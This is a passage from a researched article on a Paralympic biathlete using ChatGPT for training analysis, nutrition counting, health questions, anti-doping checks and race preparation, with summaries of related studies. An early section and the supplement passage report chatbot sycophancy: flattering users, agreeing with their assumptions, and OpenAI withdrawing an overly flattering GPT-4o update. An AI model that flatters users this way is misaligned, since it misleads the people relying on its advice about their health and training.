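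Heart rate can also drift upwards during long exercise at a constant workload, partly because the body sends more blood to the skin, as *Quantifying training response in cycling based on cardiovascular drift using machine learning* explains. If a skier averages 142 beats per minute in the first half of an easy session and 150 in the second, ChatGPT might conclude that he sped up. He can check this by comparing his speed in the two halves on similar terrain. A large drift can be a sign of fatigue, so it may still be a reason to take the next day easy.

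Murashkovskyi's description of how he felt is useful too, because a watch can't measure that. But it could also push ChatGPT towards the answer he wanted. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had become too flattering. OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, but probably didn't eliminate it.

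His prompt could bias the answer in either direction. He opened by saying how excellent he felt, which invited ChatGPT to approve of the session and keep the next few days hard. But he also asked "where" he had overdone the intensity, which implied that he had, and an agreeable chatbot might find fault with a good workout. Asking whether he had overdone it would have been more neutral.

An athlete can test for this by sending the data first, asking for an assessment, and only then describing how the session felt. Some change in the advice would be reasonable, since a session that feels easy is usually less of a strain. But if ChatGPT first rates the session as too hard and then as ideal because he enjoyed it, the new rating probably just reflects his mood.

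### Changing the next two or three days

Murashkovskyi said ChatGPT sometimes lowered the intensity, but it matters whether he or ChatGPT noticed that he was tired. In the exchanges that Lee, a runner, published, Lee noticed such problems himself. When he reported a pinching feeling in his hip, ChatGPT suggested halving the number of intervals or slowing them down, taking longer recovery jogs, and considering a clinical assessment if the discomfort persisted. Lee found that ChatGPT couldn't tell when his motivation was fading unless he told it, and in those weeks he often didn't open the chat.

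If Murashkovskyi's experience was similar, he recognised his own fatigue and ChatGPT wrote a lighter plan in response. That could still help a keen athlete who finds it hard to justify a rest.

ChatGPT can also make arithmetic mistakes when it rearranges a week of training. Lee once asked it to move an 18 km run because he had a baseball game. It sensibly kept the long run, the intervals and the tempo run on non-consecutive days, but it gave the weekly total as about 45 km. The sessions it listed come to at least 52 km, including the warm-ups, cool-downs and jogs between intervals. Users who track weekly distance would need to add it up themselves.

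Recovery is difficult to predict, even with much better data than a screenshot. *Artificial Intelligence in Endurance Sports* describes a 12-week study in which Rothschild and colleagues tried to predict how recovered 43 endurance athletes would feel the next morning. They used training load, sleep, diet, wellness ratings and heart-rate variability (the variation in time between beats). Their group model had a typical error of 11.8 points, about a sixth lower than the 14.1 points for a baseline that used none of this information.

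ChatGPT had much less information, so it should have been cautious about the second and third days. Good advice would probably have been for Murashkovskyi to do the next hard session if he slept well and felt normal on an easy ski beforehand, and otherwise to put it off by a day.

### Tests of language models on wearable data

Google researchers tested a similar task in *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva et al., 2024), using PH-LLM, a version of Gemini Ultra 1.0 fine-tuned on sleep and fitness cases. Each fitness case contained 30 days of data from a person's wearable device, including heart-rate zones, training load, sleep and resting heart rate, and an artificially generated statement about readiness and muscle soreness. The model had to rate how ready the person was to train that day and recommend what to do.

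For the final test, fitness specialists wrote their own answers to 50 cases. They then rated answers from PH-LLM, the ordinary Gemini model and other specialists using 15 questions, each scored from 1 to 5. Overall, neither model's fitness answers scored significantly differently from the specialists'. The specialists beat PH-LLM only on the analysis of training load, the part closest to what Murashkovskyi asked about. On theory, PH-LLM answered 88% of 99 practice exam questions correctly, while five professional athletic trainers averaged 71%.

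Language models often make mistakes when they reason directly about long series of numbers. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes PHIA, a system meant to avoid these mistakes by writing code to analyse the data, and a set of more than 4,000 questions for testing it.

Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, divided the work between three agents, for data analysis, health knowledge and coaching. Their data agent scored 75.6% for the quality of its analysis plans, while the ordinary Gemini model scored 53.7%. The gap was widest on checking that there was enough usable data, where the data agent scored 66.5% and the ordinary model 5.3%. A general chatbot that is sent a single screenshot may therefore give a confident interpretation of data that can't support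 one. But the study used Gemini 2 models, which are older than GPT-5, so Murashkovskyi's version of ChatGPT may have been better at noticing when data was insufficient.

They also had 45 users and three health experts compare the full system with PHIA and with a version in which the three agents answered separately. The users ranked the full system first 46.7% of the time, and the experts 66.7%. The users apparently missed some differences in quality that the experts saw, so a user's satisfaction is a limited guide to how good the advice is. Heydari and colleagues also call for tests with people with disabilities.

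More context seems to help models with wearable data, as it does with training plans. *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* cites an evaluation of 12 models on ten health tasks, in which structured prompts with information about the user improved performance by up to 23.8%. For Murashkovskyi, the most useful additions would probably have been his measured maximum heart rate, the purpose of the session and the conditions.

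### AI coaches in watches and apps

Companies have also built AI coaches into their products, so users don't have to upload screenshots. Strava's Athlete Intelligence comments on completed workouts, and Samsung's running coach recommends a plan based on heart rate, pace and estimated maximum oxygen uptake. Lee notes that the companies' announcements emphasise features and don't report how much users' performance improved.

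Google has published more about how it tests its product. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes testing Fitbit's Insights explorer with realistic user questions, automatic checks, and trained human raters, including specialists who assessed workout plans. These methods can show whether an answer is accurate and readable, but not whether following it makes a person fitter.

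In a randomised study, *Bloom* (2025), Jörke and colleagues gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language-model coach. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), people with the coach spent five times as long in the app and their attitudes to physical activity changed substantially, but the two groups were about equally active. The study was too small and short to rule out an effect on activity, but it suggests that people can like an AI coach and spend far more time in the app without exercising more.

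None of these tests of wearable systems measured whether anyone became fitter or faster. Lee's heart rate at a given pace did fall over his nine weeks of training, but he was only one runner, and a novice.

A larger trial does measure fitness, but its results weren't available when its protocol was published in August 2026. *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* (Pentikäinen, Strömmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 165 sedentary adults and randomly assign them to three equal groups. All wear an Oura Ring, which tracks activity and sleep. One group also gets Oura's language-model coach, another does supervised intervals twice a week, and the third gets only the ring. After 12 weeks, the researchers measure everyone's arterial stiffness and maximum oxygen use on an exercise bike.

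Several of the researchers work for Oura, but the staff who take the measurements don't know which group each person is in. The main comparison, between the coach and the ring alone, should show whether the coach adds anything to wearing a tracker. The result would still be weak evidence about elite athletes, because the coach encourages two to three hours of moderate exercise a week, while the sample plan for Sianky has two and a half hours of training on Monday alone.

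## Counting food and asking health questions

Murashkovskyi's team had no nutritionist, and he told OpenAI that he hadn't tracked his food before he used ChatGPT. Now he sends it what he eats, sometimes every meal for several weeks, and it adds up the calories, protein, fat and carbohydrate. He uses the totals to judge whether he is eating enough protein and to plan his meals.

In the published prompt, he listed a dozen foods, most with weights, and attached photographs of labels. He asked ChatGPT to calculate the totals, compare them with "my daily target" and say what he should adjust the next day. The prompt doesn't include the target, so ChatGPT would have had to assume one unless it had the figure from an earlier chat.

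### What his list adds up to

The figures in the table below are based on typical food-composition values for the items he listed. They use the midpoint of any range he gave and an assumed 30 ml of milk in the coffee. The last column shows how much the energy could vary because he was vague about the amount.

| Food | Amount | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) | Range (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oats, dry | 80 g | 303 | 10.5 | |
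| Walnuts | 20 g | 131 | 3.0 | |
| Kefir, 1% fat | 100 g | 40 | 3.0 | |
| Apple | 60 g | 31 | 0.2 | |
| Banana | 60 g | 53 | 0.7 | |
| Tomato | 100 g | 18 | 0.9 | |
| Cucumber | 80 g | 12 | 0.5 | |
| Bell pepper | 60 g | 16 | 0.6 | |
| Two eggs | 110–120 g | 164 | 14.5 | 157–172 |
| Wheat crispbread | 1–2 pieces, 8 g each | 44 | 1.3 | 30–59 |
| Avocado | 30–40 g | 56 | 0.7 | 48–64 |
| Espresso with milk and 7 g sugar | "some" milk | 44 | 0.9 | 33–80 |
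| **Total** | | **912** | **36.8** | **872–979** |

Oats, eggs and walnuts supply about two-thirds of the energy. The apple, tomato, cucumber and pepper weigh 300 g together but add only 77 kcal, so misjudging all four by 20% would change the total by about 15 kcal.

The milk is the vaguest item. A splash of 10 ml has about 5 kcal and 100 ml has about 52. The second crispbread matters less, at 30 kcal. A label gives the energy per 100 g, but not how much he poured or how many pieces he ate.

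If he forgot to list a tablespoon of oil, on the vegetables or in the frying pan, the count would miss about 120 kcal, which is more than the whole range in the table. He prevented one large error by writing "dry" next to the oats. If ChatGPT had taken them for 80 g of cooked porridge, it would have counted under 60 kcal instead of 303.

The bigger problem is that 912 kcal can't be a day's food for a full-time skier. A fairly inactive man of his age needs roughly 2,500 kcal. Common advice for athletes is to eat 1.2 to 2 g of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 84 to 140 g for someone who weighs 70 kg. This list has 37 g. It looks like a large breakfast, perhaps with a snack, although he asked ChatGPT for his "daily nutrition". He may have sent the other meals separately. If he didn't, ChatGPT should have started by asking what else he had eaten, because comparing this list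 with his daily target would have been meaningless.

### How accurately chatbots count

Weighing the food was probably worth the trouble. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, tested the generation of ChatGPT that was current when he began training with it. They used 195 dishes from a recipe website, an American collection of meal photographs, and their own kitchens. For each dish they gave ChatGPT different amounts of information and compared its estimates with reference values. The average errors, in either direction, were:

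| What ChatGPT received | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) | Fat (g) | Carbohydrate (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 123 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Photograph and hidden details, such as the type of fat | 92 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| Photograph and ingredient amounts | 53 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Ingredient amounts only | 67 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Murashkovskyi photographed labels rather than meals, so his request is closest to the last row, though the labels should have made the figures for packaged foods more accurate. A photo of the meal might also have helped, because without one ChatGPT sometimes couldn't determine whether an ingredient was raw or cooked.

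Nutritionists had measured the 25 home-cooked dishes directly, so these are a better test than the website recipes, whose reference values may be wrong. For the home-cooked dishes, the average error was 75 kcal from a photograph alone, 52 kcal from the ingredients alone and 29 kcal from both.

ChatGPT's calorie estimates from photographs are least accurate for the sort of meals that endurance athletes eat, such as a big bowl of porridge. For the largest quarter of the dishes, those above about 534 kcal, the average error was 225 kcal from a photograph alone and 77 kcal when ChatGPT also had the amounts. Food in bowls also produced larger errors, possibly because depth is hard to judge from a picture.

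In *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the energy and 14 nutrients in 100 g of each of 299 Chinese foods, then compared the answers with the official Chinese table. The models had no pictures and couldn't look anything up. GPT-5.2, which Murashkovskyi may have used, ranked last overall, but all nine models did well on the four figures he asked for. Their agreement with the table was excellent for energy, fat and carbohydrate, and good or excellent for protein.

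The models were much less reliable on iron, zinc and vitamin A. On potassium, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.35 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Endurance athletes need iron because blood uses it to carry oxygen. For an athlete worried about their iron level, a blood test is a better check than asking ChatGPT to add up the iron in a week of meals.

A model's estimates can also agree well on average but be far off for single foods. Even for the top-ranked model, 95% of energy errors should fall between 58 kcal too low and 56 kcal too high per 100 g.

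Having the model look up the values instead of recalling them can reduce this kind of error. *FoodScribe* (Gouda, Sala-Climent and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split a written description of a meal into ingredients and weights, and a separate program to find each ingredient in the US Department of Agriculture's food database. With GPT-5-mini, the average error over 1,995 American meals was 70 kcal, or 52 kcal when the description gave quantities. That is about as accurate as ChatGPT's direct estimates from ingredient lists, although the two studies used different meals.

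GPT-5-mini also overestimated meals by an average of 24 kcal. This bias would add up over a week of tracking, whereas random errors would partly cancel. At four meals a day, the athlete would think he had eaten almost 100 kcal more than he had. Errors also repeat if he eats the same breakfast every morning.

Murashkovskyi also asked what to change the next day, and that advice is harder to check than a sum. *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model artificial intelligence chatbots* (Solomon and Laye, 2025) tested basic and advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the second of two experiments, accuracy ranged from 61% to 89% depending on the model. These models are older than the ones he used, but even if ChatGPT's arithmetic is right, its dietary advice may be less reliable.

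### Why a normal count can be too low

Even a perfect count of calories eaten doesn't show whether an athlete is eating enough. For that, sports scientists use energy availability, the energy left for the rest of the body after exercise has used its share. They calculate it by subtracting the energy burned in exercise from the energy eaten, then dividing by fat-free mass, which is body weight minus fat:

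energy availability = (energy eaten − exercise energy) ÷ fat-free mass

Suppose a skier weighs 70 kg and has 10% body fat, so his fat-free mass is 63 kg. He eats 3,000 kcal a day, compared with the 2,500 kcal a fairly inactive man needs. Suppose also that he follows the sample week for Sianky, burning 700 kcal an hour when roller skiing and 300 kcal in the strength session.

| Day | Exercise energy (kcal) | Energy availability (kcal per kg) | Food needed to reach 45 (kcal) |
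|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday: rest | 0 | 48 | 2,835 |
| Monday: 90 min roller skiing, 60 min strength | 1,350 | 26 | 4,185 |
| Saturday: 150 min roller skiing | 1,750 | 20 | 4,585 |

Sports scientists often treat about 45 kcal per kilogram of fat-free mass as enough and anything below 30 as low. These thresholds come mainly from research on women and are less certain for men. One low day is unlikely to do much harm, but if the figure stays low for weeks, the body can save energy by cutting back on functions such as making hormones and maintaining bone. The athlete may recover more slowly and fall ill more often. Weight isn't a reliable warning, because it can stay fairly steady when the body uses less energy.

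So 3,000 kcal is enough for this skier on Sunday but far too little on Saturday. If ChatGPT compares his food with a single daily target, it could tell him on both days that he had done well.

The exercise figure is also much less certain than the food figure. If roller skiing burned 560 kcal an hour instead of 700, Saturday's training would have burned 1,400 kcal and his energy availability would be 25 rather than 20. That 350 kcal difference is several times ChatGPT's average error on a dish with weighed ingredients. Weighing food more carefully won't help much if the estimate for a long ski comes from a watch that doesn't measure the work his arms do.

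ChatGPT could still have helped here by setting a separate food target for each day of the plan, because Murashkovskyi told it about his training as well as his meals. His nutrition prompt didn't ask for this or mention that day's training, so ChatGPT would have had to link his food to his training without being asked.

The timing of meals may matter as well. If the 912 kcal on his list were breakfast on the Monday in the table, he would be 138 kcal short after the morning's roller skiing, which would burn 1,050 kcal, and that is before counting the energy his body needs to stay alive. A large dinner could make up the daily total, but he would still have gone short for much of the day. Some researchers therefore track energy balance through the day as well as the total. For *Endocrine markers of energy deficiency and within-day energy balance metrics*, elite athletes weighed everything they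 ate for four days and recorded when they ate it.

A food diary with a very low total is hard to interpret, even for researchers. The same study checked whether each athlete's reported intake was plausible, but the check can't distinguish someone who left food out of the diary from someone who ate too little. ChatGPT has the same problem, so if an athlete reports 2,200 kcal on a hard day, it should ask about missing snacks and drinks before telling him to eat more. In *Low energy availability in recreational high-intensity functional training athletes*, researchers reviewed athletes' food logs for missing information before analysing them. If the athlete's total is still low after he adds anything he missed, he should probably see a sports doctor.

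### Using ChatGPT "as a doctor"

Murashkovskyi told reporters that he had "sometimes" used ChatGPT as a doctor, but none of the coverage includes his questions, so it is impossible to judge the advice he got. The best available guide is how well other people have done with medical questions.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, published in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned some people to use one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and the rest to use any source they would normally choose, such as a search engine.

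When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, which was no better than the people without a chatbot.

Much of the problem was that people left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the ones the chatbot gave them. The models already did well at naming conditions when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix this, but asking better questions might. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said the model would ask more questions and flag possible concerns in health conversations, so Murashkovskyi may have had more help than the people in the study. His pharmaceutical training would also have helped him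 describe a problem and understand the answer.

Studies that score chatbots' answers have produced very different results. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* reports nearly 76% accuracy on everyday health questions. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) summarises an audit of five chatbots in which experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. The audit's five subjects included nutrition and athletic performance. But the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the answers to ordinary questions are problematic. They ran the tests in February 2025. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* gives the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which was more than two years old by then.

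The audit does identify a risk for athletes, who hear many dubious claims about diets and supplements. Asker Jeukendrup, a sports nutrition scientist who worked on the audit, warns in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that fluent answers are not always accurate. An athlete who asks "Which supplement will help me recover faster?" has already assumed that one will, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users may repeat that assumption in its answer.

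OpenAI published its own test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI scores each model's reply against criteria that 262 doctors helped write. GPT-4o, the best-known model in the Bean study, scored 32%, while o3, released less than a year later, scored 60%. However, HealthBench doesn't test whether people do the right thing after reading a reply, which is where the people in the Bean study had trouble.

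In January 2026 OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and health apps to ChatGPT for more personal answers, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI launches medical AI ChatGPT Health*. This could reduce the problem of people leaving things out, at least for facts in their records. Murashkovskyi could have used it only for the last two of his six months, and he hasn't said he did.

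### Medicines, supplements and doping rules

Medical advice that is sound for most people can end an athlete's season. If a skier caught a cold four days before a race and asked ChatGPT how to clear a blocked nose, a reasonable answer for the general public might include pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant. But anti-doping rules prohibit it in competition above a set concentration in the urine, so a skier who took it too close to the race could test positive.

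He would be responsible even if he had followed the advice in good faith. Under the medication guidance of the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for many sports, athletes are "solely responsible" for whatever is found in their bodies, whether or not they meant to cheat (ITA, 2025). This principle is called strict liability. A doctor who gives an athlete a banned drug may also face a sanction, but ChatGPT can't, so the athlete would be the only one punished.

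Nothing suggests that Murashkovskyi took anything prohibited or asked ChatGPT whether a medicine was allowed. But an athlete in his position would need to know several things that a quick answer could easily miss:

- **The country.** Medicines with the same name can have different ingredients abroad. A cold remedy that is safe in Ukraine might not be safe if he bought it in Germany, Poland or Italy.
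- **The route and the dose.** A cream may be permitted when an injection of the same substance isn't. Outside hospital treatment and a few similar cases, a drip of more than 100 ml in 12 hours is prohibited even if it contains only permitted substances.
- **The time.** Some substances are banned only in competition, which normally starts at 11:59 pm the night before. For a race on 8 March, the substance would have to be out of his body by 11:59 pm on 7 March, not merely by the start.

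The World Anti-Doping Agency also updates its Prohibited List at least once a year, on 1 January, which fell in the middle of Murashkovskyi's six months with ChatGPT. A model that answered from older training data, without searching the web, could have given him the previous year's rules. This would have mattered little that winter, because the *Athlete Advisory* from USADA, the US anti-doping agency, lists only one change from permitted to prohibited for 2026, in the section on manipulating blood. USADA also notes that the list doesn't name every banned substance. A substance can be banned because it belongs to a listed category, so a chatbot that searches for the name and doesn't find it could wrongly answer that the substance is allowed.

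Supplements are harder to check than medicines. Sport Integrity Australia calls them one of the biggest causes of accidental doping, because some contain banned substances that aren't on the label. Murashkovskyi's method of photographing labels works well for counting the protein in kefir, but it can't detect contamination in a protein powder, even if ChatGPT reads the label correctly.

Anti-doping bodies have said little about chatbots. USADA's *Using ChatGPT for Sports Nutrition Advice*, from the early period of ChatGPT's popularity, discusses its possible benefits and shortcomings and urges caution. ITA (2026) says athletes can check medicines with their national anti-doping organisation, the online database Global DRO, or a sports doctor or pharmacist. It also warns them not to assume that medical professionals know the Prohibited List, so asking a doctor who doesn't specialise in sport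 may be no safer than asking ChatGPT.

ChatGPT can still help by translating a foreign label and listing the active ingredients. The athlete could then check that list against the packet and look up each ingredient. Global DRO lists brands for only a few countries, which don't include Ukraine, Germany, Poland or Italy, so Murashkovskyi would have had to search by ingredient or ask Ukraine's anti-doping organisation.

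## Preparing for race day and keeping up motivation

In the last of the five prompts, Murashkovskyi told ChatGPT that he had a 12.5 km individual race "tomorrow" and that it would be warm and sunny. He said the course had been heavy that day, with some sections wet and slushy, "like mush". He asked for a 24-hour plan covering the evening, the morning, how to pace the race "in general terms", and how to recover afterward.

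This was probably the race in which he won silver. The International Paralympic Committee (IPC) scheduled the sprint races for 7 March and the individual races for 8 March, so he could have tried the course the day before. Faulkner (2026), in *Milano Cortina 2026*, reports that a German skier raced in shorts on 7 March because of the heat. The sun was out again on 8 March and the snow became slushier as the day went on, according to Biathlonworld's *China Claims Four Golds on Day Two of Paralympics Milano-Cortina 2026* (2026). But the prompt is undated, and he could have written it before another 12.5 km race during a warm spell.

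If he did write it on 7 March, he didn't mention that day's sprint race. Anyone who had skied in it would need the early evening to recover, and ChatGPT might not have known to plan for that.

### What the 24 hours should contain

A race-day plan can get a skier to the start rested, fed and not too hot, with few decisions left to make. The example below applies common sports nutrition advice to a 70 kg skier who starts at 11:00.

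| Time | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30 | Eat a familiar dinner with plenty of carbohydrate | Refills the muscles' fuel without risking an upset stomach |
| 20:00 | Pack, and agree the race plan with the guide | Leaves less to remember in the morning |
| 22:00 | Go to bed | |
| 7:30 | Eat a breakfast with 100–150 g of carbohydrate | Allows over three hours for digestion |
| 7:30–10:00 | Drink 350–700 ml, a little at a time | Replaces fluid without a full stomach at the start |
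| 9:30 | Test the skis, and check the rifle and its sound | The snow may have changed overnight |
| 10:20 | Warm up for 25 minutes, mostly easily | Prepares the heart and muscles for a fast start |
| 10:45 | Wait in the shade with a cold drink | Keeps body temperature down |
| After the finish | Ski or walk easily, put on dry clothes, drink, then eat carbohydrate and 20–25 g of protein | Starts recovery |

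The race takes a little over half an hour, so Murashkovskyi doesn't need to eat extra carbohydrate for days beforehand, as a marathon runner might. The foods he once sent to ChatGPT for counting contain roughly 110 g of carbohydrate, which would be enough for breakfast. On race morning he might leave out the walnuts and raw vegetables, because fat and fibre slow digestion.

The race-day plan should change with the weather. Wet snow grips a ski by suction, so the base needs a different wax and a coarser pattern than on cold, dry snow. Someone who can test the skis on the course should choose both, and a chatbot can only provide a reminder. A long warm-up in the sun can also leave a skier too hot before he starts.

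Sleep is harder to plan. Many athletes sleep badly before a big race, and one poor night usually does less damage than they fear. Requiring eight hours of sleep could make the night worse by giving Murashkovskyi another target to miss. A better plan would have him lie down at ten and rest, without worrying if he is awake for some of the night.

How quickly he needed to recover depended on when he raced next. According to Biathlonworld, the next biathlon event was five days later, on 13 March, and some athletes switched to cross-country races in between. Normal meals would be enough to recover over five days, but a skier racing again within a day or two should eat soon after finishing. Murashkovskyi didn't include his start time or next race in the prompt, so ChatGPT would have had to ask for both or leave those parts of the plan vague.

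### Pacing on slow snow

Most biathletes start fast, slow down in the middle and speed up on the last lap. *Mind‐Muscle‐Environment Interactions* (Edholm, Bouten and colleagues, 2026), a review of pacing in winter endurance sports, reports that the top ten finishers in World Cup individual races pace themselves more evenly than the rest. This doesn't prove that even pacing makes people faster, since a fitter skier will also slow down less.

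Experiments are better evidence, but the review describes the most relevant one, which involved 38 highly trained biathletes, in two contradictory ways. According to its text, a gentler first lap cut skiing time by about 1.5% without harming the shooting, but according to its summary table, a fast start was better. The review also describes an experiment with 34 junior cross-country skiers, in which those who normally started fast did better when they paced themselves more evenly. So a controlled start is a sensible default, particularly for someone who knows he tends to start too fast.

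Slush makes it more important to pace by effort. A skier who tries to match his lap times from firm snow will work too hard from the start. If the course softens during the race, his later laps will be slower at the same effort, and he could mistake this for fatigue. He should still push harder uphill than downhill, because biathletes spend about half their racing time climbing and extra effort saves more time there.

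Jiayun Cai of China held back early when he won the men's standing race on 8 March. He told Biathlonworld that he had watched a video of the previous day's race and decided to start a bit slower, then speed up towards the end. He is only one athlete, and he was good enough to win the day before as well.

### How hard to ski into the range

Murashkovskyi asked how to pace the effort "over the distance" but didn't mention shooting. A reply that kept to his headings might have left out how much to slow down before each shooting stop, a decision specific to biathlon.

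If he eased off enough to lose five seconds before each of the four stops, he would ski the last minute before the range about 8% slower and lose 20 seconds over the race. A miss adds 60 seconds, so easing off saves time overall if it prevents more than one miss every three races. With 20 shots a race, his miss rate has to fall by only 1.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.3%.

The sprint is different, because a miss costs a penalty loop. Zoppirolli, Fornasiero and colleagues (2026), in *Olympic Snow Sports*, put the loop at 22–25 seconds in Olympic biathlon. If the para loop takes 24 seconds, the sums are:

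| | Individual | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting stops | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of easing off | 20 s | 10 s |
| Cost of a miss | 60 s | 24 s |
| Misses it must prevent per race | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Fall in miss rate needed | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |

Easing off is therefore worthwhile in the sprint only if it improves his shooting two and a half times as much. The choice also depends slightly on class, because the same 20 seconds would add only 17.6 seconds to an NS1 skier's counted time.

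Elite biathletes slow down before they shoot. For *Characterization of the Heart Rate Response during Biathlon*, Hoffman and Street (1992) recorded American biathletes' heart rates during competitions. The rates averaged about 90% of maximum while skiing, fell by 10–12 beats a minute over the last 50–60 seconds before the firing line, and were at 85–87% of maximum on arrival.

Whether this improves their shooting seems to depend on their position. *Effect of exercise intensity on biathlon standing shooting performance and rifle movement* (2025) tested 19 male biathletes, who shot standing up, first at rest and then after roller skiing at increasing effort. Their accuracy was about the same at rest and at up to 84% of maximum heart rate. At race pace, about 90% of maximum, the odds of a miss were 2.2 times as high as at rest, and near maximum effort they were 2.8 times as high. An athlete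 who misses 10% of his shots at rest would therefore miss about 20% at race pace, or two more in every 20 shots. Accumulated fatigue could explain some of this increase, because everyone did the hardest efforts last.

But para biathletes, including the vision-impaired, shoot lying down, which is much steadier, and the evidence for easing off is weaker. Hoffman, Gilson and colleagues (1992), in *Biathlon Shooting Performance after Exercise of Different Intensities*, found that prior effort affected elite American biathletes' accuracy when they stood but had little effect when they lay down. Luchsinger, Talsnes and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of a Biathlon Sprint Competition and Associated Laboratory Determinants of Performance*, tracked 11 elite men through a race and found no relationship between heart rate at the start of shooting and hits, in either position. The biathletes in *A Comparison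 of Frontal Theta Activity During Shooting* hit 80% of their targets when rested and 81% after six minutes of hard roller skiing. However, their heart rates averaged only 64% of maximum while they shot, so they had already recovered a good deal.

*Unveiling the impact of varied load intensities on para-biathletes’ performance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the one experiment with para biathletes. Sixteen members of the Chinese national team shot lying down after working on a ski machine. They got the most hits and shot fastest at the middle of three intensities, 85% of maximum heart rate, rather than at 70% or 100%. The researchers suggest that athletes at 70% were not alert enough. But the paper contains contradictions. It calls one difference non-significant although the reported p-value, 0.03, is below its own threshold of 0.05, and it defines "100%" as anything from 85% to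 100%. None of the 16 athletes was in a vision-impaired class.

These studies can't rule out a benefit large enough to matter to Murashkovskyi. A researcher would need about 4,700 shots at each level of effort to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 8.3%, far more than any of these experiments had. Murashkovskyi couldn't test this in competition, because he would need 235 individual races at each level of effort. He might manage it in training, as world-class biathletes fire over 20,000 shots a season. ChatGPT would be useful for keeping the tally and working out when he had enough shots to draw a conclusion.

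The heat gave athletes another reason to slow down because it could affect their breathing. Scott Meenagh, a British sit-skier who raced 12.5 km on 8 March, told ParalympicsGB (2026) that the heat had brought on "a little bit of hyperventilation" and that he had needed to take an extra beat. Athletes hold their breath for each shot, so hyperventilation is a serious problem when shooting. Heavy breathing might also make it harder for Murashkovskyi to follow the aiming tone, but none of the athletes in these experiments aimed by ear.

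Slowing down slightly over the last minute before each stop is probably worth trying, because it loses so little time. Doubling the loss to ten seconds a stop would add 40 seconds to a race. To make up for that, it would have to prevent two misses every three races, which is a lot to expect when he shoots lying down.

### Routines under pressure

Murashkovskyi valued the race-day plan because it gave him a simple routine, "so I'm not improvising under stress", and let him concentrate on execution. If he has already decided when to eat and warm up, a delay or a bad night is less likely to unsettle him.

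Sports psychologists have studied a narrower kind of routine called a pre-performance routine, a set of thoughts and actions an athlete goes through just before a task, such as taking two breaths and looking at the target before a free throw. In biathlon, it could be lying down, settling the rifle, breathing out and listening for the tone, in the same order every time.

*The effectiveness of pre-performance routines in sports*, a meta-analysis of 112 effect sizes, found that athletes improved by 0.31 standard deviations after learning a routine. In experiments with a comparison group, the effect was 0.64 when there was little pressure, and it was also moderate to large under pressure. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a 2026 position statement from Exercise and Sports Science Australia, says routines help under pressure regardless of age, gender or skill. Simple routines seem to work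 as well as elaborate ones.

Not every trial has found that routines help. In *Investigating cumulative effects of pre-performance routine interventions in beach volleyball serving*, Wergin, Beckmann and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 54 players to one of three routines or to a control group. The researchers then filmed the players serving, to add pressure, and no group served more accurately than the others. The test was small, with ten serves per player, and the players had only just learned their routines.

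This research is much stronger evidence for a routine at the range than for a 24-hour schedule. Researchers have mostly tested tasks that athletes start when they are ready, such as serving or bowling. Shooting in biathlon is close to that, although biathletes are being timed. None of these studies tested whether it helps athletes to know the day's schedule in advance, such as what time breakfast is.

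A routine also has to be familiar. If Murashkovskyi asked ChatGPT for a new plan before every race, he might end up trying a new warm-up or breakfast for the first time on race day. It would be safer to draft one plan with ChatGPT, test it at less important races, and reuse it with changes only for the weather and start time. Athletes may be more committed to a routine they helped design, according to the position statement, and a conversation with ChatGPT could be a good way to design one.

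### ChatGPT "as a psychologist"

Besides nerves, Murashkovskyi had to cope with drone and missile attacks that could interrupt his sleep. He hasn't said whether he discussed the attacks with ChatGPT, so "psychologist" could mean long conversations about the war or a few encouraging words before a hard session.

He also hasn't explained how ChatGPT motivated him. It may have made training easier to start. He told OpenAI that using it to plan his weeks "reduces planning fatigue", and an athlete with a plan doesn't have to decide what to do. Reminders and praise could help too, but only if he opens the chat. Lee, the half-marathon runner, often didn't open it when his motivation was low.

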